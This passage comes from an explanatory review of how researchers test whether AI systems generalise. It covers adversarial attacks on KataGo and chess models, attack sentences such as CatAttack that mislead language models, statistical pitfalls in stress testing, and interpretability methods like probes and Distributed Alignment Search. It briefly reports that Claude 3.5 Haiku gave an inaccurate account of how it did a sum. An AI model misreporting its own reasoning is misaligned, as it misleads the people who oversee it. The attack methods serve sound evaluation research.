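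After the arms race, KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries if it had at least 16 visits. But each new adversary changed the size or position of the ring, or the shape of the stones inside it. To a person, these are all the same trick and about equally easy to stop. KataGo seems to have learned to counter the versions it saw without learning a rule that covers the rest, so the defence failed to generalise.

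The transformer's defeat is evidence against the idea that convolutional networks cause the weakness, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program only plays opponents that share its weaknesses. They also think training on a far larger collection of attacks might eventually fix the problem. In the arms race, however, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

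In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. It had a measured 23.9% probability of falling for the ring attack, compared with 70.4% for a purely convolutional network of the same depth. The test used 24 games from Wang and colleagues, so it measures resistance only to a fixed attack. KataGo had also become resistant to the attacks it trained on, but new adversaries still beat it.

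### Strong and weak searches

Chess allows a cleaner comparison of search methods, because a program can check whether a move is legal. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small GPT-2-style models on lists of chess moves, without giving them the rules. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the most data chose a legal move between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

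The researchers then had each model play black in 1,000 games, each starting with a different ten-move opening from its training data. White made only legal moves and succeeded if the model ever replied with an illegal one. The table gives white's success rate for five ways of choosing its moves against two models, both trained to predict the next item in a game.

| How white chose its moves | Model trained on 10 million random games | Model trained on 16 million human games |
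|---|---|---|
| The legal move the model itself would prefer | 17.2% | 28.7% |
| A random legal move | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| The legal move the model thought least likely | 51.6% | about 7% |
| The move that most disturbed a readout of the board from the model's activations | 54.1% | about 6% |
| The move that made an illegal reply most probable | 97.2% | about 39% |

Two of the three directed searches did worse than random moves. An evaluator who tried only those two on the second model would have seen a failure rate of 6% or 7% and might have reported that the model resisted attack. Searching directly for illegal replies raised the rate to about 39%, and starting the games with 60 random moves instead of a familiar opening raised it to 86.4%. The model had appeared reliable partly because the test positions resembled its training games.

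The harmless baseline in the first row, where white just plays the moves the model prefers, shows that failures can appear without an adversary. Another model, trained on the same ten million random games but to predict all the legal moves at once, made an illegal move in 90% of games under this baseline. Many models trained this way broke down once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in the training data.

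### Searches for sentences that mislead language models

Researchers first did this kind of search on language models largely by hand. HANS, a test set from 2019, tested whether models that judge if one sentence follows from another were simply answering yes whenever the two sentences shared their words. "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", but leading models of the time got most examples of this sort wrong. For contrast sets, introduced in 2020, experts made small edits to existing test items, usually so that the right answer changed. On Dynabench, a platform launched the same year, people wrote questions that a current model would get wrong, and others checked them. Because these questions were written to make a particular model fail, a low score on them isn't an estimate of ordinary accuracy.

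More recent searches are automated. The irrelevant sentences in GSM-Symbolic followed a fixed plan, but in 2025 CatAttack searched for sentences that made a model fail at mathematics. It ran the search on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, then added the sentences it found to problems for stronger reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. CatAttack reported that one of these sentences, an irrelevant remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, could more than double a model's chance of a wrong answer.

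A doubled error rate can still be small. A model whose error rate rises from 2% to 4% still gets 96% of problems right. Repeated attempts also raise the measured error rate. Suppose an evaluator tries three sentences on each problem and counts the problem as broken if any of them produces a wrong answer. A model with a random 2% error rate would then "break" on 5.9% of problems (1 − 0.98³) even if the sentences had no effect. The fair comparison is with three runs of the original problem, scored the same way.

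### When the worst result is partly luck

The same effect appears whenever an evaluator looks through many results and reports the worst. Suppose a test has 50 groups of 40 questions, and the system's true accuracy is 90% in every group. Chance alone gives each group's score a standard deviation of about 4.7 percentage points, and the lowest of the 50 scores will be about 78% on average. An evaluator who reports that group as a weakness is mistaking a chance difference of about 12 points for a real one.

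The remedy is to test the suspicious group again on fresh questions. With 200 of them, a group whose true accuracy is 90% will usually score between 86% and 94%, and one whose true accuracy is 78% will usually score between 72% and 84%. The evaluator has to define the group before seeing the new results, because choosing it afterwards could again pick out a group that scored low by chance.

If a chess-playing model always gives the same answer to the same input, one illegal move proves that it hasn't fully learned the rules, however many games the search needed. If a system's answers vary between runs, the evaluator should repeat the run on the same input, because a model that errs at random 2% of the time will make about 20 errors in a thousand rewordings, and these could be mistaken for effects of the wording.

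*Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turned the remedy into a formal procedure for comparing workflows, which are ways of organising a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks. A team might pick the workflow with the best average score and then search for types of task where its advantage disappears. The choice of workflow and the choice of task types depend on the same results, so both can be due to chance.

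Their procedure splits the tasks into a discovery set and a confirmation set. On the discovery set, it looks for a rule that weights the tasks to make the winner's advantage as small as possible. The rule can use only facts known before a run, such as the length of the goal or the tools required. The researchers then freeze the rule and repeat the comparison on the confirmation set, with error margins that cover all the planned claims together. If small changes to the discovery data would have produced a different rule, the researchers make no claim.

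In one study, researchers ran three workflows twice on each of 80 tasks with a small open model, Qwen3-8B. On the 40 discovery tasks, a workflow that added planning and checking beat the basic one by 3.75 percentage points, or three extra successes in 80 attempts. On the 40 confirmation tasks, there was no difference. The rules for finding weak task types were also too unstable to use. Their highest stability score was 0.37, and the researchers had required 0.60.

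This doesn't prove that the two workflows are equally good, because 40 tasks are too few to detect a modest difference. To check that the procedure could find a real weakness, Xu and colleagues planted one in simulated data with 200 confirmation tasks, five times as many as in the real study. The procedure found and confirmed the weakness in only 64.6% of trials.

### What a break says about generality

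KataGo's defeats show that it does not play well against every opponent, since one who knows about the fault can trigger it at will. They hardly affect claims about its average play, because closed rings of this kind are rare in normal games, and people who use KataGo to analyse such games will seldom encounter the fault.

People also make systematic errors. They see two equal lines as different lengths when the arrowheads at the ends point in different directions, but we don't conclude that they can't judge length. Similarly, one successful attack doesn't show that a system has failed to generalise.

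But people who learn about such a mistake can guard against every version of it. Someone who knows about the illusion can use a ruler, and a novice who hears about the ring can learn to defend against it in all its forms. KataGo trained on many examples of the ring and still lost to new variants. This supports the narrower conclusion that KataGo has not learned a general rule for judging whether a ring is safe, even though it judges most other groups far better than people do.

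A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because some faults may be too small and well hidden for any practical number of queries to find, and a search can also miss a large one. Wang and colleagues' adversary trained for 545 million steps, and until nearly 500 million it struggled whenever KataGo used tree search. Researchers who stopped at 450 million might have concluded that tree search was a sufficient defence. In Tseng and colleagues' arms race, the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits, which made the network look safe. But the ninth adversary won 42% against the same network at 16 times as many visits.

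For this reason, an evaluator who reports a failed search should also run the same search on a system with a known fault of a similar kind. For Go, that could be the version of KataGo from before the repairs. If the search can't find the ring there with the same access and budget, its failure on a newer program is very weak evidence that the program is sound.

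## Examining the mechanism inside the model

A few tests can prove much more if the evaluator already knows how a system works, for example that it adds numbers by applying one rule to every column. Interpretability researchers try to learn how real models work by examining their internals. Much of this research assumes that a model will generalise on a task if and only if it has learned a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for it, according to *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025).

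To support a claim of generality in this way, researchers have to find a procedure in the model, show that the model's answers depend on it, and show that the model still uses it on inputs unlike the ones they studied. This requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't do it with models that run only on a company's servers. Most published studies examine small or openly available models.

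### Reading activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and chooses an answer based on the total. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave Llama3-8B problems such as "226 − 68 =" and trained linear probes to read the answer at each position in each layer. The probes succeeded only at the final position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, which suggests that the later layers produce the answer.

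A linear probe may succeed because it has memorised its own training data. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this, called a control task, in which the labels are random. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents the difference between nouns and verbs. They train one linear probe on the real labels and another on labels assigned to each word by a coin toss. The model can't have learned the coin tosses, so if the second probe gets familiar words right in new sentences, it must have memorised their labels. A score of 97% on the real task means little if the control score is 93%, but much more if it is 60%.

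Even with a good control, a linear probe can find information that the model doesn't use. For example, a probe might detect from the activations for "226" that the number is even, whether or not any later step depends on this. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations.

Linear probes also find only what researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to overcome this limit. It learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a few "features" at a time, chosen from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature will have a recognisable meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several problems with this method. Some features never become active, some duplicate others, and training with a new random seed can produce a different set.

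Sparse autoencoders have also given disappointing results on shifted data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary baselines across 113 datasets. The features gave no consistent advantage with small training sets, wrong labels or covariate shift. One possible reason is that a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations only approximately, so it can lose information that a linear probe on the original activations could still use.

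### Removing and copying activations

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. If accuracy falls, the model probably relied on that component. But the activations may never normally be zero, so setting them to zero could itself disrupt the model and cause the fall. If accuracy doesn't fall, another component may have done the same job.

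With an activation swap, researchers can test a more specific prediction than with ablation. They run the model on two inputs and copy one component's activations from one run into the other. Nikankin and colleagues paired problems such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =". If a component carries information that determines the answer, copying its activations from the second problem into the first should make 158 less likely and 38 more likely. Ablation could only show that the model became worse at producing 158.

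Testing every component in this way can identify a circuit, a small set of components that together perform a task. In Llama3-8B, the circuit for arithmetic contained a few attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and most of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position.

The researchers checked the circuit by replacing the activations of everything outside it with averages. They measured the model's score for the correct answer, relative to its highest score for any answer, and calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

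faithfulness = (score with circuit only − score with nothing) / (score with full model − score with nothing)

"Nothing" means every component is set to its average. If the score is 1 for the full model, 0.2 with nothing and 0.968 with only the circuit, faithfulness is (0.968 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.96. Nikankin and colleagues measured an average of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

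The 96% figure covers only problems that Llama3-8B answered correctly, with numbers up to 1,000. The circuit may not explain the model's mistakes, and longer numbers may involve other components.

### Swapping one value in the PriceTag task

Copying a whole component's activations copies everything they represent. To test a hypothesis about an algorithm, researchers need to copy one intermediate value and leave the rest unchanged.

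In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this with Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model. In their PriceTag task, the model must say whether a price lies between two bounds. One possible algorithm computes two true-or-false values, "above the lower bound" and "below the upper bound", and answers yes if both are true. The table shows what should happen if researchers copy only the first value from one question (the source) into another (the base).

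| Run | Question | Above lower bound | Below upper bound | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Is 5 between 2 and 8? | True | True | Yes |
| Source | Is 4 between 6 and 9? | False | True | No |
| Base after the swap | Is 5 between 2 and 8? | False (copied) | True | No |

The prompt still asks about 5, 2 and 8, so an answer of no would suggest that the copied activations influence the model's decision. But the source's final answer is also no, so the researchers might have copied that instead. A different source, "Is 9 between 3 and 7?", can distinguish the two. Its answer is no, but 9 is above the lower bound. Copying "above the lower bound" from this source should leave the base's answer as yes, while copying the final answer should change it to no.

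A network usually spreads such a value over many activations, and each activation may also represent other things. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) looks for directions in the space of activations that represent the value. The swap is then

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) · r_base + QᵀQ · r_source

Here r_base and r_source are lists of activations from the two runs. The rows of Q are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Multiplying a list by QᵀQ keeps only the part along those directions, and multiplying by the identity matrix I leaves the list unchanged. The formula takes the part along those directions from the source and everything else from the base.

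Suppose there are only two activations, the base is (3, 1), the source is (1, 5) and Q is the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The base's value along Q is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and the source's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6. The swap moves the base two units along Q, to (4.2, 2.6). Both activations change, but only the value along Q matches the source's.

DAS starts with arbitrary directions and makes many swaps. For each swap, the proposed algorithm determines what the answer should be, and training adjusts Q to make the network give that answer. The researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. If 860 of 1,000 swaps match, IIA is 0.86.

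### Four explanations of Alpaca's answers

Wu and colleagues used a version of DAS that also learns how many directions a value needs. They compared four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly. The last column gives approximate scores when random directions replace the learned ones.

| Value in the proposed algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
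| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two bounds as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly, which limits how closely it can follow an algorithm that is always right. The results clearly favour the boundary checks over the other two. Each score is the best over many positions in the text, seven layers and three random seeds, so all four scores are probably somewhat too high. This affects the comparison less, because the researchers chose every algorithm's score in the same way.

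The researchers then tested whether the directions still worked on different questions. Directions learned with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 with those bounds and 0.95 with bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. IIA was 0.83 both when they added irrelevant text before the instructions and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". These results are better evidence of a general mechanism than the original score, because the directions had not been trained on these variations.

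The tests still covered only gaps of $2.50 to $7.50 between the bounds, because Alpaca made errors when the bounds were close together or far apart. A mechanism found within this range doesn't show that the model can judge whether a price lies between $4.10 and $4.20.

Finding the mechanism also doesn't guarantee that the model will answer correctly. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, the algorithm with two boundary checks still had an IIA of up to 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model used the same mechanism on these questions and narrowly missed the right answer.

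### When the search creates the match

For Alpaca, the DAS search had 16.8 million adjustable numbers, enough that it might make a network appear to follow an algorithm it hasn't learned. Wu and colleagues checked for this by running the search on the first layer of a randomly initialised model of the same size, which could not do the task. The highest IIA was 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. When they applied the same directions to the altered questions, IIA fell to zero.

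DAS uses only straight directions, but the underlying theory doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, and under fairly weak conditions, some map can match any neural network perfectly to any algorithm. One condition is that different inputs produce different activations. Intuitively, a flexible enough map can then recover the input from the activations and do the algorithm's calculation itself.

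This also held in experiments. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John were at the shop, and John gave a bag to", a model should continue with "Mary". With flexible maps, IIA reached 100% for this task on randomly initialised language models. The algorithm could also be matched to small trained models that could not solve the task.

Restricting the map to straight directions avoids this problem, but DAS would then miss any values that the network represents in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. They did find that the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as language models trained, so a map's simplicity may be informative. Researchers should at least run the same search on an untrained network, as Wu and colleagues did.

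A perfect match can also hide a less general mechanism. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, studied a network that judged whether one word entailed another, as "poodle" entails "dog" because every poodle is a dog. The researchers found a perfect match for a value representing whether the entailment held, but they could break that representation down into the identities of the words. The network may therefore have depended on which words it saw, in which case it would have no basis for judging new ones. In another task, judging whether two items were equal, the researchers could not break the representation down in this way.

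*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed that an explanation of a network's mechanism need not be unique, because many different algorithms may match the same network equally well.

Swaps can also create combinations of activations that the network would never produce by itself, like the (4.2, 2.6) in the example above. The network's response to such a combination may not show how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this problem.

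### A general algorithm for modular addition

The clearest case of a network learning a general algorithm is a small one trained on modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used 113 instead of 12 and trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

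The network had learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and full turns don't change the result, as on a clock. The angle for a number a is w_k · a, where w_k = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network combines the sines and cosines of the angles for a and b to get those of w_k(a + b). It then gives every possible answer c a score based on cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

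A single frequency would give some wrong answers almost the same score as the correct one, so the network adds the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). For example, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, where the correct answer scores 1, but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

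The researchers confirmed this with ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions clearly worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss (a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes) by 70%. When they removed the ten directions, two per frequency, that carry the result from the MLP to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

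This evidence also explains the sudden improvement on unseen pairs. From about 1,400 to 9,400 passes, accuracy on those pairs stayed low while the network gradually built the circular algorithm. It then lost most of its memorised answers, and accuracy jumped. Test scores alone would have shown an evaluator no progress during those 8,000 passes.

The algorithm is general only within a fixed range. The network receives each number from 0 to 112 as a separate symbol and has no symbol for 113 or above. Its creators could also test it on every possible pair, so they didn't need to understand the mechanism to prove that the network worked. The study is mainly evidence that training can produce a general algorithm and that researchers can find it.

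### One algorithm or several

Other networks trained on the same task appear to work differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above the Clock algorithm and describes another, the Pizza algorithm. A Pizza network averages the positions of the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The direction of the line through the centre and this midpoint depends only on the sum. If the points are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and the signal is weak. These networks often run several imperfect copies of the method in parallel. Small changes to a network's width or the strength of its attention can determine which algorithm it learns.

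In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency in the network narrows down the possible answers, and together they pick out one. The researchers found this pattern in several types of network with one to four layers. The number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus (the number at which counting starts again).

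Researchers had earlier proposed a universal algorithm for both modular addition and combining permutations, but a later study of networks trained on permutations found a different mechanism, which gives some reason for caution. McCracken and colleagues' account has more support for modular addition, and they present its extension to other tasks as a hypothesis to test.

Both the Clock and the Pizza versions can solve the task, so which one a network uses may not matter for a claim of generality. It matters more to an evaluator looking for weak spots, because pairs of numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle are an obvious place to test a Pizza network but not a Clock network.

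### How language models do arithmetic

Large language models learn arithmetic from general text and seem to perform it less neatly. Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons in the later MLPs of Llama3-8B and found many that respond to simple patterns. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as whether the first number is even.

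Several patterns together can identify an answer that none of them identifies alone. Suppose a model has three rules for 226 − 68. One makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for answers from 140 to 165, and the third for answers that end in 8. Only 158 fits all three. The researchers call this kind of mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each later layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. An automatic method matched 91% of these neurons to patterns that the researchers had defined. To test whether the patterns mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern dropped by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, while accuracy on other problems dropped less.

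They also examined 50 problems that the model got right and 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules did not explain the errors. Instead, the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

Nikankin and colleagues found similar mechanisms in Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. But all four models can read a multi-digit number as a single unit, which makes it hard to work column by column. The researchers say models that read one digit at a time might work differently. They also chose the categories of patterns by hand, so they could have missed a more unified mechanism that produces similar patterns.

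*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the answer, while another works out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5. Together, they produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the 1, so its description was not good evidence of what it had done.

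Some of the same features were active in very different contexts, such as when the model worked out the year a numbered journal volume was published. This is better evidence of generality than more correct sums would be, because the text contained no explicit addition problem. But the researchers examined an approximate replacement for the model, built from features like those of a sparse autoencoder. They said the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

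Work on larger models has not closed this gap. Barez and colleagues write that models' abilities have grown faster than researchers' understanding of how the models work.

### A board inside an Othello model

Othello is a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from random legal games. The training data did not include the board or the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal about 0.01% of the time.

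The researchers then tried to read the state of the board from the model's activations. Linear probes did badly at classifying each square as black, white or empty, but more flexible classifiers were wrong on only about 2% of squares. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers edited its activations to represent a board on which one disc had changed colour. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when that board could never occur in a real game. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the board state than the classifiers' accuracy alone.

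A later study found that linear probes worked well when the researchers used them to test whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. The model had represented the board from the current player's point of view. The first linear probes' failure had therefore shown only that the researchers were testing for the wrong distinction.

*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 post, reported that the model computes the board and the legal moves through many separate rules about local patterns. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a model can represent the board accurately and still use rules of thumb to compute it. Researchers still disagree, mainly about whether to call the result a "world model" and how well it would work on unusual games.

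### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues studied a similar question in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict planets' positions accurately. Newton's law of gravitation also predicts orbits, but it applies to many other problems. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

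To test whether the model had learned something like this law, the researchers trained it further to predict forces. Its predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a simple formula that matched them, they got expressions that made no physical sense. The formula also changed with the solar systems they used. They concluded that the model had learned rules specific to its original task.

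The researchers tested what the model could easily learn next, but did not trace its internal computation. The model's failure to predict forces also doesn't prove that it had no general method for predicting orbits. A planet that orbits a single star follows an ellipse, and a model could calculate the planet's position from the shape of the ellipse without representing any force. Such a method would work for any orbit of that kind but be of little use for other problems in mechanics. The study is good evidence against the claim that the model had learned Newton's law, and weaker evidence about how well it would predict unfamiliar orbits.

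In the same paper, Othello models given additional training to reconstruct the board often produced wrong boards that had the same legal next moves as the real one. The researchers suggest that the models keep mainly what they need to choose a legal move. This is compatible with the accurate boards that Li and colleagues read from activations, because the tests measure different things. A classifier can find information that has little influence on what a model learns from a few new examples.

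### Can rules of thumb be general?

The distinction these studies often draw between general algorithms and collections of rules of thumb is less sharp than it sounds. In McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition, each frequency only narrows down the answer, as each rule for 226 − 68 does. The network still generalises, because its rules together give the right answer for nearly every pair. The school method of addition also relies on memorised sums of digits, yet it works for numbers of any length.

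A collection of rules can therefore be as general as the task requires. Nikankin and colleagues accept this for Othello, where the board has only 64 squares and enough rules about local patterns could identify every legal move. They think arithmetic is different because no rule of thumb is likely to work for all possible results. A neuron that recognises answers from 150 to 180 doesn't help with a sum in the millions, so a model would need more such neurons as numbers grew. But this argument applies only to rules tied to particular sizes. A rule about final digits works for numbers of any size if the model can find the final digit.

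To judge how far a "bag of heuristics" generalises, evaluators need to know which inputs the rules together cover, and what the model does when no rule applies or when rules conflict. Researchers who have identified the rules can test the model on such cases. For Llama3-8B, these might be subtractions whose answers fall where few range neurons are active, or where the active neurons support a neighbouring number almost as strongly as the correct one.

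## Predicting behaviour on new inputs from the inside

An evaluator who has found a mechanism inside a model can use it to predict what the model will do on untried inputs. Checking these predictions tests the explanation more strictly than showing that it fits the inputs it came from, because the predictions can turn out wrong. Reliable predictions would also save work, since evaluators often don't have the right answers to new questions.

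Researchers have tried to predict whether a particular answer is right, which rule a model will apply to unfamiliar inputs, and whether a model that solves a problem will also solve variants of it.

### Forecasting whether an answer is right

Huang and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. They chose five tasks for which earlier research had found at least part of the mechanism, and changed each task in two ways. They looked for changes that lowered accuracy without changing how the model solved the task.

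| Task | What the model has to do | Changes, with accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Name tracking | Find the name that appears only once in a sentence | Chinese names (98% to 83%); reworded question (98% to 71%) |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two bounds | New currency symbol (96% to 91%); typing errors (96% to 80%) |
| Cities | Name a city's country after seeing solved examples | Japanese template (90% to 86%); all examples from Suriname (90% to 72%) |
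| Multiple choice | Answer exam questions from MMLU, a collection covering 57 subjects | Options called Alfa, Bravo and so on (65% to 60%); extra option claiming that A is correct (65% to 55%) |
| Harry Potter | Follow an instruction not to reveal knowledge of the books | Longer passages (97% to 96%); reworded question (97% to 92%) |

A common way to forecast a model's errors is to use its confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. Another is to train a linear probe on the activations at the last word of the prompt, using examples of right and wrong answers. Neither method requires knowing how the model does the task.

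Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, does require it. In a typical name-tracking prompt, Anna and Ben are at the library and Ben gives a lamp to someone, so the answer is Anna. Earlier research suggests that a model first computes whether the answer is the first or second name in the list, then copies the name in that position.

The researchers use Distributed Alignment Search on familiar prompts to find the directions that represent this position. They then swap the position from the new prompt into a run on a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly.

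| Run | Names in order | Repeated name | Position of the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompt | Carl, Dana | Carl | Second | Dana |
| New prompt | Anna, Ben | Ben | First | Anna |
| Familiar prompt after the swap | Carl, Dana | Carl | First (copied) | Carl |

They repeat the swap with many familiar prompts, and the score is the share of those prompts for which the model gives the predicted name. If the model computed the position properly for the new prompt, the copied value should work in almost any familiar prompt, so a high score predicts that the model's answer is right. A low score suggests that the model got its answer in some other way and is more likely to be wrong.

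Value probing uses the same directions but takes less computation. The researchers train a classifier to tell "first" from "second" on familiar prompts, then apply it to the new prompt. If the classifier gives "first" a probability of 0.98, they predict that the model will answer correctly. If it gives 0.55, the activations lie near the boundary between the two values, so the researchers predict an error. Value probing takes one pass through the prompt, while counterfactual simulation with 20 familiar prompts takes 20 extra runs. Once the researchers have found the directions, neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which can be hard to collect for a task the model usually gets right.

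### How the forecasts held up

The researchers measured each method by its AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The usual methods can fail badly, as they did on the reworded name-tracking prompts. The AUC-ROC for the model's confidence fell from 0.935 on familiar prompts to 0.650 on reworded ones, and for the linear probe at the last word it fell from 0.822 to 0.444. The probe's result on the reworded prompts varied enough between runs that it may have been at chance. The AUC-ROC for value probing barely changed, from 0.804 to 0.805.

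The next table compares the methods on seven of the ten changes. For confidence and counterfactual simulation, it shows the best result among the versions tried.

| Change | Confidence | Linear probe at last word | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name tracking, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| PriceTag, new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Cities, Japanese template | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
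| Cities, examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten changes, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% better than that of earlier methods. Its performance depended partly on knowing how to read the model's answers. On PriceTag with a new currency symbol, the method scored 0.856 when the researchers extracted the yes or no from each reply, but only 0.624 when they used the probabilities of the opening words. Value probing was erratic, holding steady on the reworded name-tracking prompts but scoring 0.611 with Chinese names.

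The name-tracking scores need careful interpretation because the researchers have to decide which position the copied value in a swap should represent. The method lets them take that position from either the new prompt or the model's answer. Taking it from the prompt amounts to using the right answer, which the other methods don't have. Taking it from the model's answer avoids this, but a wrong position would then look like a success if the model computed it cleanly. In any case, an evaluator who knows the complete algorithm for a task can compute the right answers directly and doesn't need a forecast.

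The cities task is closer to a case where a forecast would be useful, because no short algorithm gives a city's country. The researchers put solved examples from a single country in the prompt and repeated the test with seven countries. Accuracy fell from 89% with examples from Vietnam to 72% with examples from Suriname. (The paper's main table lists 78% accuracy beside the Suriname scores, but its appendix gives that figure for Panama.) Over the same range, the AUC-ROC of the best confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93.

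One possible reason is that, having just seen two cities in Suriname, a model may confidently repeat "Suriname" for a city in Kenya while still representing the city as Kenyan. Copying that representation into an ordinary prompt would then produce "Kenya", and the mismatch with the model's original answer would reveal the error.

### When only part of the mechanism is known

On the multiple-choice questions, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence on familiar prompts (0.785 against 0.810) and only slightly better than confidence when the researchers added the misleading option. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how little they knew about the mechanism. Questions on abstract algebra and international law share only their format, so the researchers could study only how the model turns its choice into the name of an option.

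That part of the mechanism can work correctly even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model misremembers a treaty and settles on the second option. It may represent "second option" clearly and answer B accordingly. A swap would confirm that it chose B, but the error happened earlier, in a part of the computation that the researchers had not described.

Huang and colleagues also compared different places in the network. Sets of directions that worked better in swaps were generally better at forecasting right answers, but some directions in early layers strongly affected the answer and were still poor at forecasting errors. The researchers think this is because the model computes those values easily whether or not its final answer is right. To forecast errors, an evaluator therefore needs to find the step that goes wrong.

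The results also don't show how the method would work on the largest models. On the cities task with familiar prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 on a 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.649 for the best confidence score. The researchers didn't run it on a 70-billion-parameter model, where confidence alone reached 0.898, because it would have taken too much computation.

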